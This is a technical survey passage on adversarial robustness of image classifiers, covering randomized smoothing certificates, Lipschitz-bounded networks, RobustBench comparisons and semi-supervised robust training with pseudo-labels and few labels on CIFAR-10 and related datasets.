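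Sampling more noisy copies of each image only slightly increases the largest radius that can be certified. Ten times as many copies raise this limit from 0.80 to 0.95, and reaching 1.74 would take about four trillion copies per image. Adding more noise also raises the limit, but it lowers accuracy. With 10,000 copies, certifying a radius of 1.74 requires σ to be at least 0.54, which is more than half the range from black to white, and few CIFAR-10 images would be recognisable under that much noise. On ImageNet, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. For a radius of 3.0, it was 1.0, which gave 44% and 12%. Smoothing is therefore most useful for small budgets, where moderate noise is enough.

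### Stability training with pseudo-labels

The formula holds for any base classifier, but it gives useful radii only if the base classifier is accurate on noisy images. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 14, more than 30 times the certified radius of 0.435. A network trained on clean images has had no training on noise like this, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) says this is why smoothing an ordinary network tends to work poorly. Cohen and his co-authors trained the base network on noisy copies of the labelled images. Later methods trained it on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier or, as in diffusion-denoised smoothing, used a generative model to remove the noise before classification.

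Stability training is another remedy. Carmon and colleagues kept the robust loss from their adversarial training but replaced the worst perturbation in the ball with random noise:

$$L_{\mathrm{stab}}(\theta,x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The second term now penalises the network for changing its prediction on a noisy copy of the image. For an unlabelled image, y is still the pseudo-label from the ordinary classifier.

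Drawing noise takes much less computation than running PGD. Stability training ran for 156,000 gradient steps in 40 hours on two GPUs, using less than a fifth of the computing time per step that adversarial training needed.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 2/255. The first two rows are smoothed classifiers with a certified l2 radius of 0.435. The other rows are from earlier work that targets the l-infinity norm directly. Convex and interval bounds both compute a region containing every output the network could give for inputs in the ball, then check that the correct class scores highest throughout that region.

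| Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training with 500,000 unlabelled images | 63.8% | 80.7% |
| Stability training, labelled images only | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| Convex bounds, single network | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Convex bounds, several networks | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| Interval bounds | 50.0% | 70.2% |

The unlabelled images added 5.2 points, several times the variation of about half a point between training runs. The semi-supervised classifier led the best earlier single network by 9.9 points, so almost half of the lead came from other changes, such as a better architecture and training objective. The several-network version of convex bounds certified almost the same share of images, and its guarantee had no sampling error, but its accuracy on clean images was 16.6 points lower.

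The unlabelled images added 3 to 5 points of certified accuracy across the l2 radii that Carmon and colleagues plotted. On SVHN, removing the labels from the extra images lowered certified accuracy by at most about one point. On CIFAR-10, pseudo-labelling with 8,000 labels was enough to beat the certified accuracy of the supervised baseline with all 50,000. However, the filter that selected the unlabelled images had used all 50,000 labels, so the true label count is higher than 8,000.

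### Certificates from a single pass

Other certificates need no sampling because they limit how fast the network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the vector of scores by more than L times that distance. With z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ for the two highest scores and l2 distances throughout, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

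$$R=\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If L is 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the radius is 0.6/√2 = 0.424, or 108/255. One ordinary pass through the network gives the scores, and the guarantee is deterministic.

A small L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually so large that the certified radii are close to zero. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of at most 1, for instance by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. They also train for large margins, though a large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is also small. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues show that an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 vanished within an l2 distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24.

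The same approach can produce l-infinity certificates without converting from l2. If L limits how fast the scores change when both inputs and scores are measured in l-infinity, the √2 in the formula becomes 2. The networks built from l-infinity distances mentioned in the discussion of budgets use this property.

### What generated images have added

Training on generated images has considerably raised the accuracy that deterministic methods can certify. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, generated images of each class, and used that class as the pseudo-label. They discarded the fifth of the images that a separate classifier rated least likely to match their labels. Their network certified 78.1% of test images at an l2 radius of 36/255 and 53.5% at 108/255.

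Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the same generated images to train a larger network whose weight matrices stay orthogonal throughout training. Their results allow a comparison at a fixed network size:

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, no generated images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million parameters, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
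| 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

In the first two rows, the gain from generated images grows with the radius, from 6.0 points at 36/255 to 11.6 at 108/255. Overfitting probably explains part of this. Without generated images, a network with 64 million parameters had lower clean accuracy than the one with 256 million but higher certified accuracy at 108/255 (45.9%).

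These results provide little evidence about learning from few labels, because the generator used all the CIFAR-10 labels and the classifier that filtered its images had been pre-trained on 940 million other images with weak labels.

For the l-infinity norm, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a deterministic certified accuracy of 41.78% at 8/255, the best result at the time. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 cannot certify any prediction at this customary budget. Generated images improved certified accuracy by up to 5.28 points across four architectures and both norms. The best classifiers tested only by attack keep about 73% accuracy at 8/255, but they are different networks, so the gap of about 30 points reflects both a real difference in robustness and the looseness of the proofs.

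More generated images bring diminishing returns. In the same 2023 experiments, one million images closed most of the gap between training and test accuracy, and ten million made little further difference. Brau and colleagues cite a later measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, so the amount of data needed for each further gain grows quickly.

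Carmon and colleagues' smoothed classifier from 2019 still outperforms the newer deterministic networks at some radii. It certified 63.8% of images at a radius of 0.435, while the largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.424. LipNeXt does better at 36/255, where it certifies 81.7% of images, more than the 80.7% that the smoothed classifier gets right with no attack. LipNeXt is therefore the better choice for very small budgets, and also if clean accuracy matters most or the user needs a guarantee with no sampling error.

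Smoothing also remains ahead at larger radii on ImageNet. At an l2 radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 37% of a sample of 500 images in 2019, while the best LipNeXt network certified 22.4% in 2026. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it scales to large networks.

### The costs and limits of a certificate

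Certifying an image by smoothing takes thousands of network evaluations. Carmon and colleagues needed 19 hours on two graphics processors to certify a classifier, while their PGD attack took half an hour on four. Cohen and colleagues, using a deeper network and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation, since 100 copies are often enough.

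Robust self-training also had lower clean accuracy with stability training and smoothing (80.7%) than with adversarial training (89.7%), although both versions used the same images, pseudo-labels and architecture.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f, which may fail on a perturbed image when run once without noise. An evaluator should therefore check that the deployed system takes the majority vote. Even then, the system only approximates g from a finite sample. The guarantee rules out a wrong majority for g within the certified radius, but an attacker there may still be able to bring the sampled vote so close to a tie that the system abstains.

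Sampling also leaves a small chance that a certificate is false. With α = 0.001, we expect at most ten false certificates among 10,000 images. These could inflate certified accuracy by up to 0.1 percentage points on average, which is less than the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

The l-infinity guarantee weakens as images get larger. An l2 radius of 0.435 covers an l-infinity radius of 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, but only about 0.3/255 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. Larger images can tolerate more noise, which offsets some of the loss. A better conversion from l2 to l-infinity would not help, because the tightness proof shows that some base classifier with the same class probabilities fails at a corner of any larger l-infinity ball. A larger l-infinity radius requires a different kind of noise or more information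 about the network.

Deterministic certificates can also be wrong because of the software that computes them. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and too large a certified radius. Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a certifier classed a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

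Attacks are still worth running on a certified classifier. If PGD finds an adversarial example within the radius of a deterministic certificate, either the proof or its implementation is wrong. For a smoothed classifier, the evaluator should repeat the majority vote on the perturbed image with many fresh noisy copies, because a single sampled answer may differ from the true majority by chance.

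## How results change with norm, budget and number of labels

Two robust accuracies are directly comparable only if they were measured on the same test set with the same norm, budget and attack. Even then, the networks may differ in size, in number of labels and in the extra images they were trained on. To find the effect of any one of these, we need two results that match on the others, and few published pairs do.

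### Comparing published scores

The table below covers CIFAR-10 only. Most of the networks are Wide ResNets, named by depth and width, so a 28-10 network has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. The rows marked "Gowal, 2020" come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, in which Gowal and colleagues trained large networks with and without extra unlabelled images. A dash marks a missing figure.

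| Classifier | Norm | Budget | Labels | Unlabelled or generated images | Network | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | l-infinity | 0.031 | 50,000 | None | 34-10 | AutoAttack | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Gowal, 2020 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 50,000 | None | 70-16 | AutoAttack + MultiTargeted | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | l-infinity | 8/255 | 50,000 | 200,000 from the web | 106-8 | AutoAttack | 86.5% | 56.0% |
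| Robust self-training | l-infinity | 8/255 | 50,000 | 500,000 from the web | 28-10 | AutoAttack | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Gowal, 2020 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 50,000 | Web images | 70-16 | AutoAttack + MultiTargeted | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 50,000 | 300 million generated | 94-16 | AutoAttack | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | l-infinity | 8/255 | 4,000 | 32,000 from CIFAR-10 | 28-8 | 20-step | – | 54.1% |
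| Robust self-training, rerun | l-infinity | 8/255 | 4,000 | CIFAR-10 images | Wide ResNet | AutoAttack | – | 46.7% |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | l2 | 0.435 | 4,000 | 32,000 from CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | Not named | – | 66.3% |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | l2 | 0.87 | 4,000 | 32,000 from CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | Not named | – | 53.9% |
| Gowal, 2020 | l2 | 0.5 | 50,000 | None | 70-16 | AutoAttack | 90.9% | 74.5% |
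| Gowal, 2020 | l2 | 0.5 | 50,000 | Web images | 70-16 | AutoAttack | 94.7% | 80.5% |

The two l-infinity networks from 2020 are the best-matched pair. They share an architecture, a budget and an attack, and the one trained with extra images is 8.7 points more robust. Robust self-training beats TRADES by 7.1 points under the PGD attack that Carmon and colleagues used and by 6.4 points under AutoAttack, which is stronger, so it keeps most of its advantage. Its network is also smaller than the TRADES network, so a larger network cannot explain the advantage.

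The two l-infinity rows with 4,000 labels are not comparable, because unsupervised adversarial training was tested with a 20-step attack and the other method with AutoAttack. Unsupervised adversarial training scored 7.4 points higher, but its 106-layer version scored 7.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under the 20-step attack. If its 4,000-label network lost as much, the two methods would be about level.

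The choice between two attacks matters less when both are strong. According to RobustBench, adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered the l-infinity scores of the 2020 networks by at most 0.06 points, so their scores can be compared with plain AutoAttack scores. Designers may tune their defences to a shared attack, so Croce and colleagues invite outside adaptive evaluations.

### The l-infinity record and what produced it

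In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, achieved by the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million generated images. The newest entries in that copy date from 2024.

This record is 14.2 points above robust self-training, but the network is also far larger. The leaderboard has enough 28-10 networks to separate the two effects roughly:

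| Year | Extra images for a 28-10 network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 from the web (robust self-training) | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Web images | 89.5% | 62.8% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 2023 | 20 million from a newer generator | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 2024 | 20 million generated | 92.2% | 67.7% |

With the architecture fixed, robust accuracy rose by 8.2 points in five years. Another 6.0 points came with a bigger network and more images. The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. Using a hundred times as many images coincided with a gain of 2.7 points in 2021, while a newer generator in 2023 coincided with a gain of 3.9 points with a fifth as many images. Training methods also changed between these papers, so the split is approximate.

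The first generated images matched web images on robust accuracy but gave lower clean accuracy. With a 70-16 network, 100 million generated images gave 66.1% robust and 88.7% clean accuracy in 2021, compared with 65.9% and 91.1% for web images the year before. Images from the 2023 generator closed the gap in clean accuracy.

Network size matters more when there are many extra images. Uesato and colleagues found that with their larger training sets, robust accuracy was low even on the training images, so the network was too small to fit them. Most of their gain over TRADES under the MultiTargeted attack came from using deeper networks. Testing a semi-supervised method only on a small network may therefore understate its benefit, while results from only a large network may include gains that come from the network's size.

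### Results in l2

Much less evidence exists for l2. Uesato and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels at l2 radii of 0.435 and 0.87, where the l2 balls contain the l-infinity balls of radius 2/255 and 4/255, respectively. They do not name the attack.

| l2 radius | 4,000 labels only | Plus 32,000 unlabelled images | Plus the same images with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.435 | 47.3% | 66.3% | 70.3% |
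| 0.87 | 32.7% | 53.9% | 55.2% |

The last two figures in the bottom row are probably swapped in the original, so the table shows them in the corrected order. As printed, the network with unlabelled images scores 55.2% and the one with true labels 53.9%. This is possible, since the 1.3-point difference is only about two standard errors. But according to the accompanying text, unlabelled images give a gain of 21 points, which is over 90% of the gain from labelled ones. The corrected order matches this, with a gain of 21.2 points, or 94% of 22.5, whereas the printed order would give 22.5 points and 106%. The printed order makes sense at the smaller radius.

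The unlabelled images gave 83% of the benefit of labelled ones at a radius of 0.435 and 94% at 0.87. Splitting the robust error into a classification part and a stability part suggests why labels mattered more at the smaller radius. A weaker attacker causes fewer failures, so a larger share of the remaining failures are images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. True labels help with those images more than pseudo-labels do.

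Scores at the customary l2 budget of 0.5 are much higher than scores at 8/255 in l-infinity. The late-2020 RobustBench tables include several methods whose designers trained one network for each norm, with the same architecture. These include the 2020 networks, ordinary adversarial training from the Robustness software library, MMA training and adversarial weight perturbation. MMA training is designed to increase the distance between images and the decision boundary. Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. All scores below are AutoAttack scores, with MultiTargeted added for the l-infinity scores in the last two rows.

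| Method | Network | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA training | 28-4 | 66.1% | 41.4% | 24.7 |
| Robustness library | ResNet-50 | 69.2% | 49.3% | 20.0 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 34-10 | 73.7% | 56.2% | 17.5 |
| Gowal, 2020, no extra images | 70-16 | 74.5% | 57.1% | 17.4 |
| Gowal, 2020, web images | 70-16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.7 |

These differences reflect how the two customary budgets were chosen, not a general tendency for networks to resist l2 attacks better, and a larger l2 budget would reverse them. A defence that scores 70% at an l2 budget of 0.5 matches ordinary adversarial training from 2019, while 70% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 would be close to the record.

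For the 2020 networks, extra images raised robust accuracy by 6.0 points in l2 and 8.7 points in l-infinity. They removed 24% of failures in l2 and 20% in l-infinity, so the benefit looks similar in the two norms relative to the number of failures at the start.

Later work with generated images raised the l2 figure further. Wang and colleagues reported 84.9% at an l2 budget of 128/255 (the usual 0.5), and their 2023 diffusion model also set an l-infinity record.

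### Training in one norm and attacking in the other

A network trained against l2 attacks does poorly against l-infinity attacks, as the AutoAttack scores from Scionis and colleagues showed. Maini and colleagues compared both directions on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 0.03 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. Their figures, rounded here, give the accuracy under their strongest combination of attacks in each norm.

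| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity, 0.03 | l2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 83% | 51% | 57% |
| l2 | 90% | 28% | 62% |
| l-infinity, l2 and l1 together | 81% | 48% | 64% |

Training in l-infinity transferred much better to the other norm than training in l2 did, probably because it included longer perturbations. An l2 budget of 0.5 limits perturbations to an l2 length of 0.5, while an l-infinity budget of 0.03 allows lengths up to 1.66. Training in l2 therefore omitted the long, spread-out perturbations that the l-infinity attack uses. Training in l-infinity included long perturbations, though not ones concentrated on a few pixels.

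The last row comes from a combined method by Maini and colleagues. At each step of the training attack, they computed the best step for each norm, including l1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), and kept whichever raised the loss most. Compared with training for l-infinity alone, this lowered l-infinity robustness by about 3 points and clean accuracy by 2 points. Compared with training for l2 alone, it lowered clean accuracy by about 9 points, which is a large loss for a user who only needs l2 robustness.

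The combined network also appears to be more robust in l2 than the network trained only for l2, which suggests that the l2-only network was not strong. The Robustness library's l2 network has 69.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The architecture and attack differ, but the comparison suggests that training for several norms reduces l2 robustness somewhat too.

A defence claimed to be robust in both norms needs a joint score, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in both norms. This score is usually lower than either separate score. The stability term in robust self-training can be defined for any set of perturbations, so designers could use the same unlabelled images to train for several norms.

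### Whether the gain from unlabelled images grows with the budget

Carmon and colleagues plotted the accuracy of their robust self-training network and the published TRADES network at a range of l-infinity budgets, tuning the PGD attack separately for each network and budget. The semi-supervised network was more accurate at every budget, and its lead grew from 4.8 points with no attack to 7.1 points at 8/255.

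The gain in robust accuracy from unlabelled images can't keep growing with the perturbation budget, because accuracy approaches zero at large budgets both with and without them. If unlabelled images increase the smallest successful perturbation by 1/255 for every image, the gain at a budget of 8/255 is the share of images for which that perturbation used to be between 7/255 and 8/255. If that share is 4%, the gain is 4 points. At 40/255, where almost no image was still robust, the same increase gives a gain of nearly zero. The gain in points therefore depends on how steeply the accuracy curve falls at the chosen budget as well as on how much the network improved.

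Certified accuracy on SVHN gives a full set of numbers, free of any doubt about the strength of the attack. Carmon and colleagues compared smoothed classifiers trained on the 73,000 core images alone and with the 531,000 extra images, whose labels they had removed:

| Certified l2 radius | Labelled images only | Plus unlabelled images | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
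| 0 | 90.1% | 93.2% | 3.1 | 31% |
| 0.22 | 80.2% | 84.5% | 4.3 | 22% |
| 0.435 | 65.0% | 69.7% | 4.7 | 13% |
| 0.555 | 55.0% | 59.5% | 4.5 | 10% |

The gain in points rises and then levels off, while the share of failures removed falls steadily. Restoring the true labels of the extra images would have added only 0.3 or 0.4 points at each of these radii.

The other experiments follow the same pattern. For robust self-training against TRADES, the share of failures removed fell from 32% with no attack to 16% at 8/255. In the l2 experiment with 4,000 labels, it fell from 36% at a radius of 0.435 to 32% at 0.87, although the gain in points rose. Whether the gain grows with the budget therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or as the share of failures removed.

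At a small budget, much of a semi-supervised defence's gain in robust accuracy may come from higher clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is the product of clean accuracy and the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. At 8/255, that share was 69.7% for robust self-training (62.5/89.7) and 65.3% for TRADES (55.4/84.9). Higher clean accuracy accounts for about 3.1 of the 7.1-point gain (4.8 × 0.653), and the higher survival rate for the other 4.0. As the budget approaches zero, nearly every correctly classified image survives, and the whole gain comes from clean accuracy. If a semi-supervised defence leads by 5 points both at 1/255 and with no attack, there is no demonstrated improvement in stability.

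### From thousands of labels to hundreds

The 2019 methods work well with a few thousand labels. Under the 20-step attack at 8/255, the accuracy of unsupervised adversarial training fell only from 54.1% with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels to 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000. With 1,000 labels, it was still 15 points more accurate than supervised training on 4,000 labels alone.

Carmon and colleagues varied the number of labels from 2,000 to 32,000, adding the rest of the CIFAR-10 training images to their 500,000 web images as unlabelled data. This kept the total number of images fixed, so only the quality of the pseudo-labels changed. With 8,000 labels, accuracy under their PGD attack about matched that of the best supervised network trained with all 50,000, and with 2,000 labels it was only 2 points lower. These counts again exclude the labels used to filter the web images.

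Results get worse quickly with fewer labels. Yang and colleagues scored robust self-training and unsupervised adversarial training with AutoAttack at different numbers of labels, and both did poorly when labels were scarce. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the network that assigns the pseudo-labels.

### Why pseudo-labelling fails with very few labels

The robust network learns to repeat the labelling network's answers and keep them stable. Given enough unlabelled images, its clean accuracy is therefore close to the labelling network's, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than its clean accuracy. In the label-noise experiment by Uesato and colleagues, a labelling network trained on 500 images was right only 52% of the time. If a robust network copied those answers and 70% of its correct answers stayed correct under attack, as with robust self-training at 8/255, its robust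 accuracy would be about 36%. More unlabelled images could make its answers more stable but couldn't make more of them correct.

This is compatible with the result of that experiment, in which robust training still gained 6.3 points over the supervised baseline with 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong, because the robust network there also had 4,000 true labels. A real 500-label method has only the 500 true labels that were used to produce the poor pseudo-labels.

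The gain also depends on the type of labelling mistake. A labelling network with little training makes systematic mistakes, such as calling most frogs on green backgrounds deer, which the robust network might learn as easily as a correct rule. Random mistakes follow no rule and tend to cancel out. At the highest noise level, the gain was 8.0 points with random wrong labels and 6.3 points with the labelling network's own mistakes.

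The Gaussian model gives a rough idea of how fast pseudo-labels lose their value. If a fraction p of them are right, each pseudo-labelled point is worth (2p − 1)² of a labelled one:

| Pseudo-labels that are right | Pseudo-labelled points needed to replace one labelled point |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 |
| 84% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 6 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 55% | 100 |

Uesato and colleagues could prove that one label is enough to learn a robust classifier from unlabelled data because their theorem assumes very little noise. Under that assumption, a classifier built from one labelled point is already over 99% accurate, so its pseudo-labels are nearly perfect and the unlabelled points only have to supply robustness. On CIFAR-10, one label per class gives far lower accuracy, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem shows that robustness needs no more labels than ordinary accuracy does, but a method still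 has to reach ordinary accuracy with the labels it has.

### Better pseudo-labels

One remedy is to train the labelling network on the unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues predicted that this would help considerably when labels are few, and called their results with few labels a crude lower bound.

Yang and colleagues put the idea into practice, taking their labelling network, or teacher, from an existing semi-supervised method such as FixMatch. FixMatch uses a network's confident predictions on lightly distorted images as labels for heavily distorted copies. The robust network then learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of only its top class. If the teacher gives an image 55% frog and 45% deer, an ordinary pseudo-label would be just "frog", which loses the teacher's uncertainty.

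They also change the stability term. The usual bound on the robust error counts every image whose prediction changes under attack, including those that the network gets wrong anyway. Yang and colleagues multiply the penalty for each unlabelled image by a weight, and one of the weights they derive is the estimated chance that the network's current answer is right:

$$w(x)=\sum_c p_T(c\mid x)\,p_\theta(c\mid x),$$

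where the subscript T marks the teacher's probabilities and θ the robust network's. If the robust network gives an image 80% frog and 20% deer and the teacher gives it 90% and 10%, the weight is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If the teacher instead says 20% frog and 80% deer, the weight is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Training then puts less effort into stabilising an answer that the teacher thinks is wrong, which matters most when labels are few and many answers are wrong.

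Yang and colleagues report that training with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, 8% of the total, gives clean and robust accuracy comparable to supervised adversarial training with all the labels. Their claim covers supervised algorithms, not the best supervised networks. In the comparison with ARMOURED, their method scored 47.4% under AutoAttack, while the best RobustBench network trained without extra or generated images scores 58.1%. That network is much larger, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of using fewer labels.

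SNORD (Wu et al., 2024) also brings newer semi-supervised methods into robust training, improving the pseudo-labels and limiting the harm from wrong ones. It does not use a pre-trained robust network. Wu and colleagues report that, at 8/255 under AutoAttack, SNORD reaches 90% of the robust accuracy of full supervision with less than 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, which is fewer than 50 images, or five per class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reaching the same percentage took just under 2% of the labels.

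The 90% is the ratio of SNORD's robust accuracy to that of a fully supervised network. If full supervision gives 50% robust accuracy, SNORD's result corresponds to 45%. A weaker supervised baseline makes the ratio easier to reach, so the absolute figures are also needed to judge the result.

### Learning robust features without labels

BYORL, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not use pseudo-labels. It builds on BYOL, which trains a network without labels. The network takes one distorted copy of an image and predicts the internal features that a slowly updated version of the same network computes from another copy. BYORL adds adversarial perturbations during this stage to make the features robust. Labels are needed only afterwards, to fit a linear classifier to the features, and the classifier is robust even with ordinary training.

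Zhai and colleagues similarly used a single label in the Gaussian model. Gowal and colleagues found that pseudo-labelling deteriorated sharply as labels became scarce, and that BYORL was up to twice as accurate. They report near-record robustness on CIFAR-10 against both l2 and l-infinity attacks with as few as 500 labels.

The BYORL paper also claims an l2 record, with 77.61% accuracy under attack at a budget of 128/255, against 72.91% for earlier work. The abstract does not name the attack. The 72.91% matches the AutoAttack score of a ResNet-50 on RobustBench, but by late 2020 that network was fourth in the l2 table. The 2020 networks of Gowal and colleagues had already reached 74.5% without extra images and 80.5% with them. BYORL's score was therefore good but no longer a record by the time of publication, and the abstract does not state that it was achieved with 500 labels.

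### Labels used for tuning

Papers that report results with few labels often don't count the labels used to choose settings. Uesato and colleagues tuned their learning-rate schedule on 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images set aside for validation, so their 4,000-label result used 14,000 labels in total, although only 4,000 were used in the training loss.

The omission matters more as the stated number of labels falls. With 50 labels, almost none can be spared for validation. Even a validation set of 50 images can't distinguish 45% robust accuracy from 55%, because the standard error is about 7 points. Designers who report a result with 50 labels must have taken their settings from earlier work, another dataset or labels they did not count. An evaluator can test this by repeating the training on a new dataset with the published settings and no further tuning.
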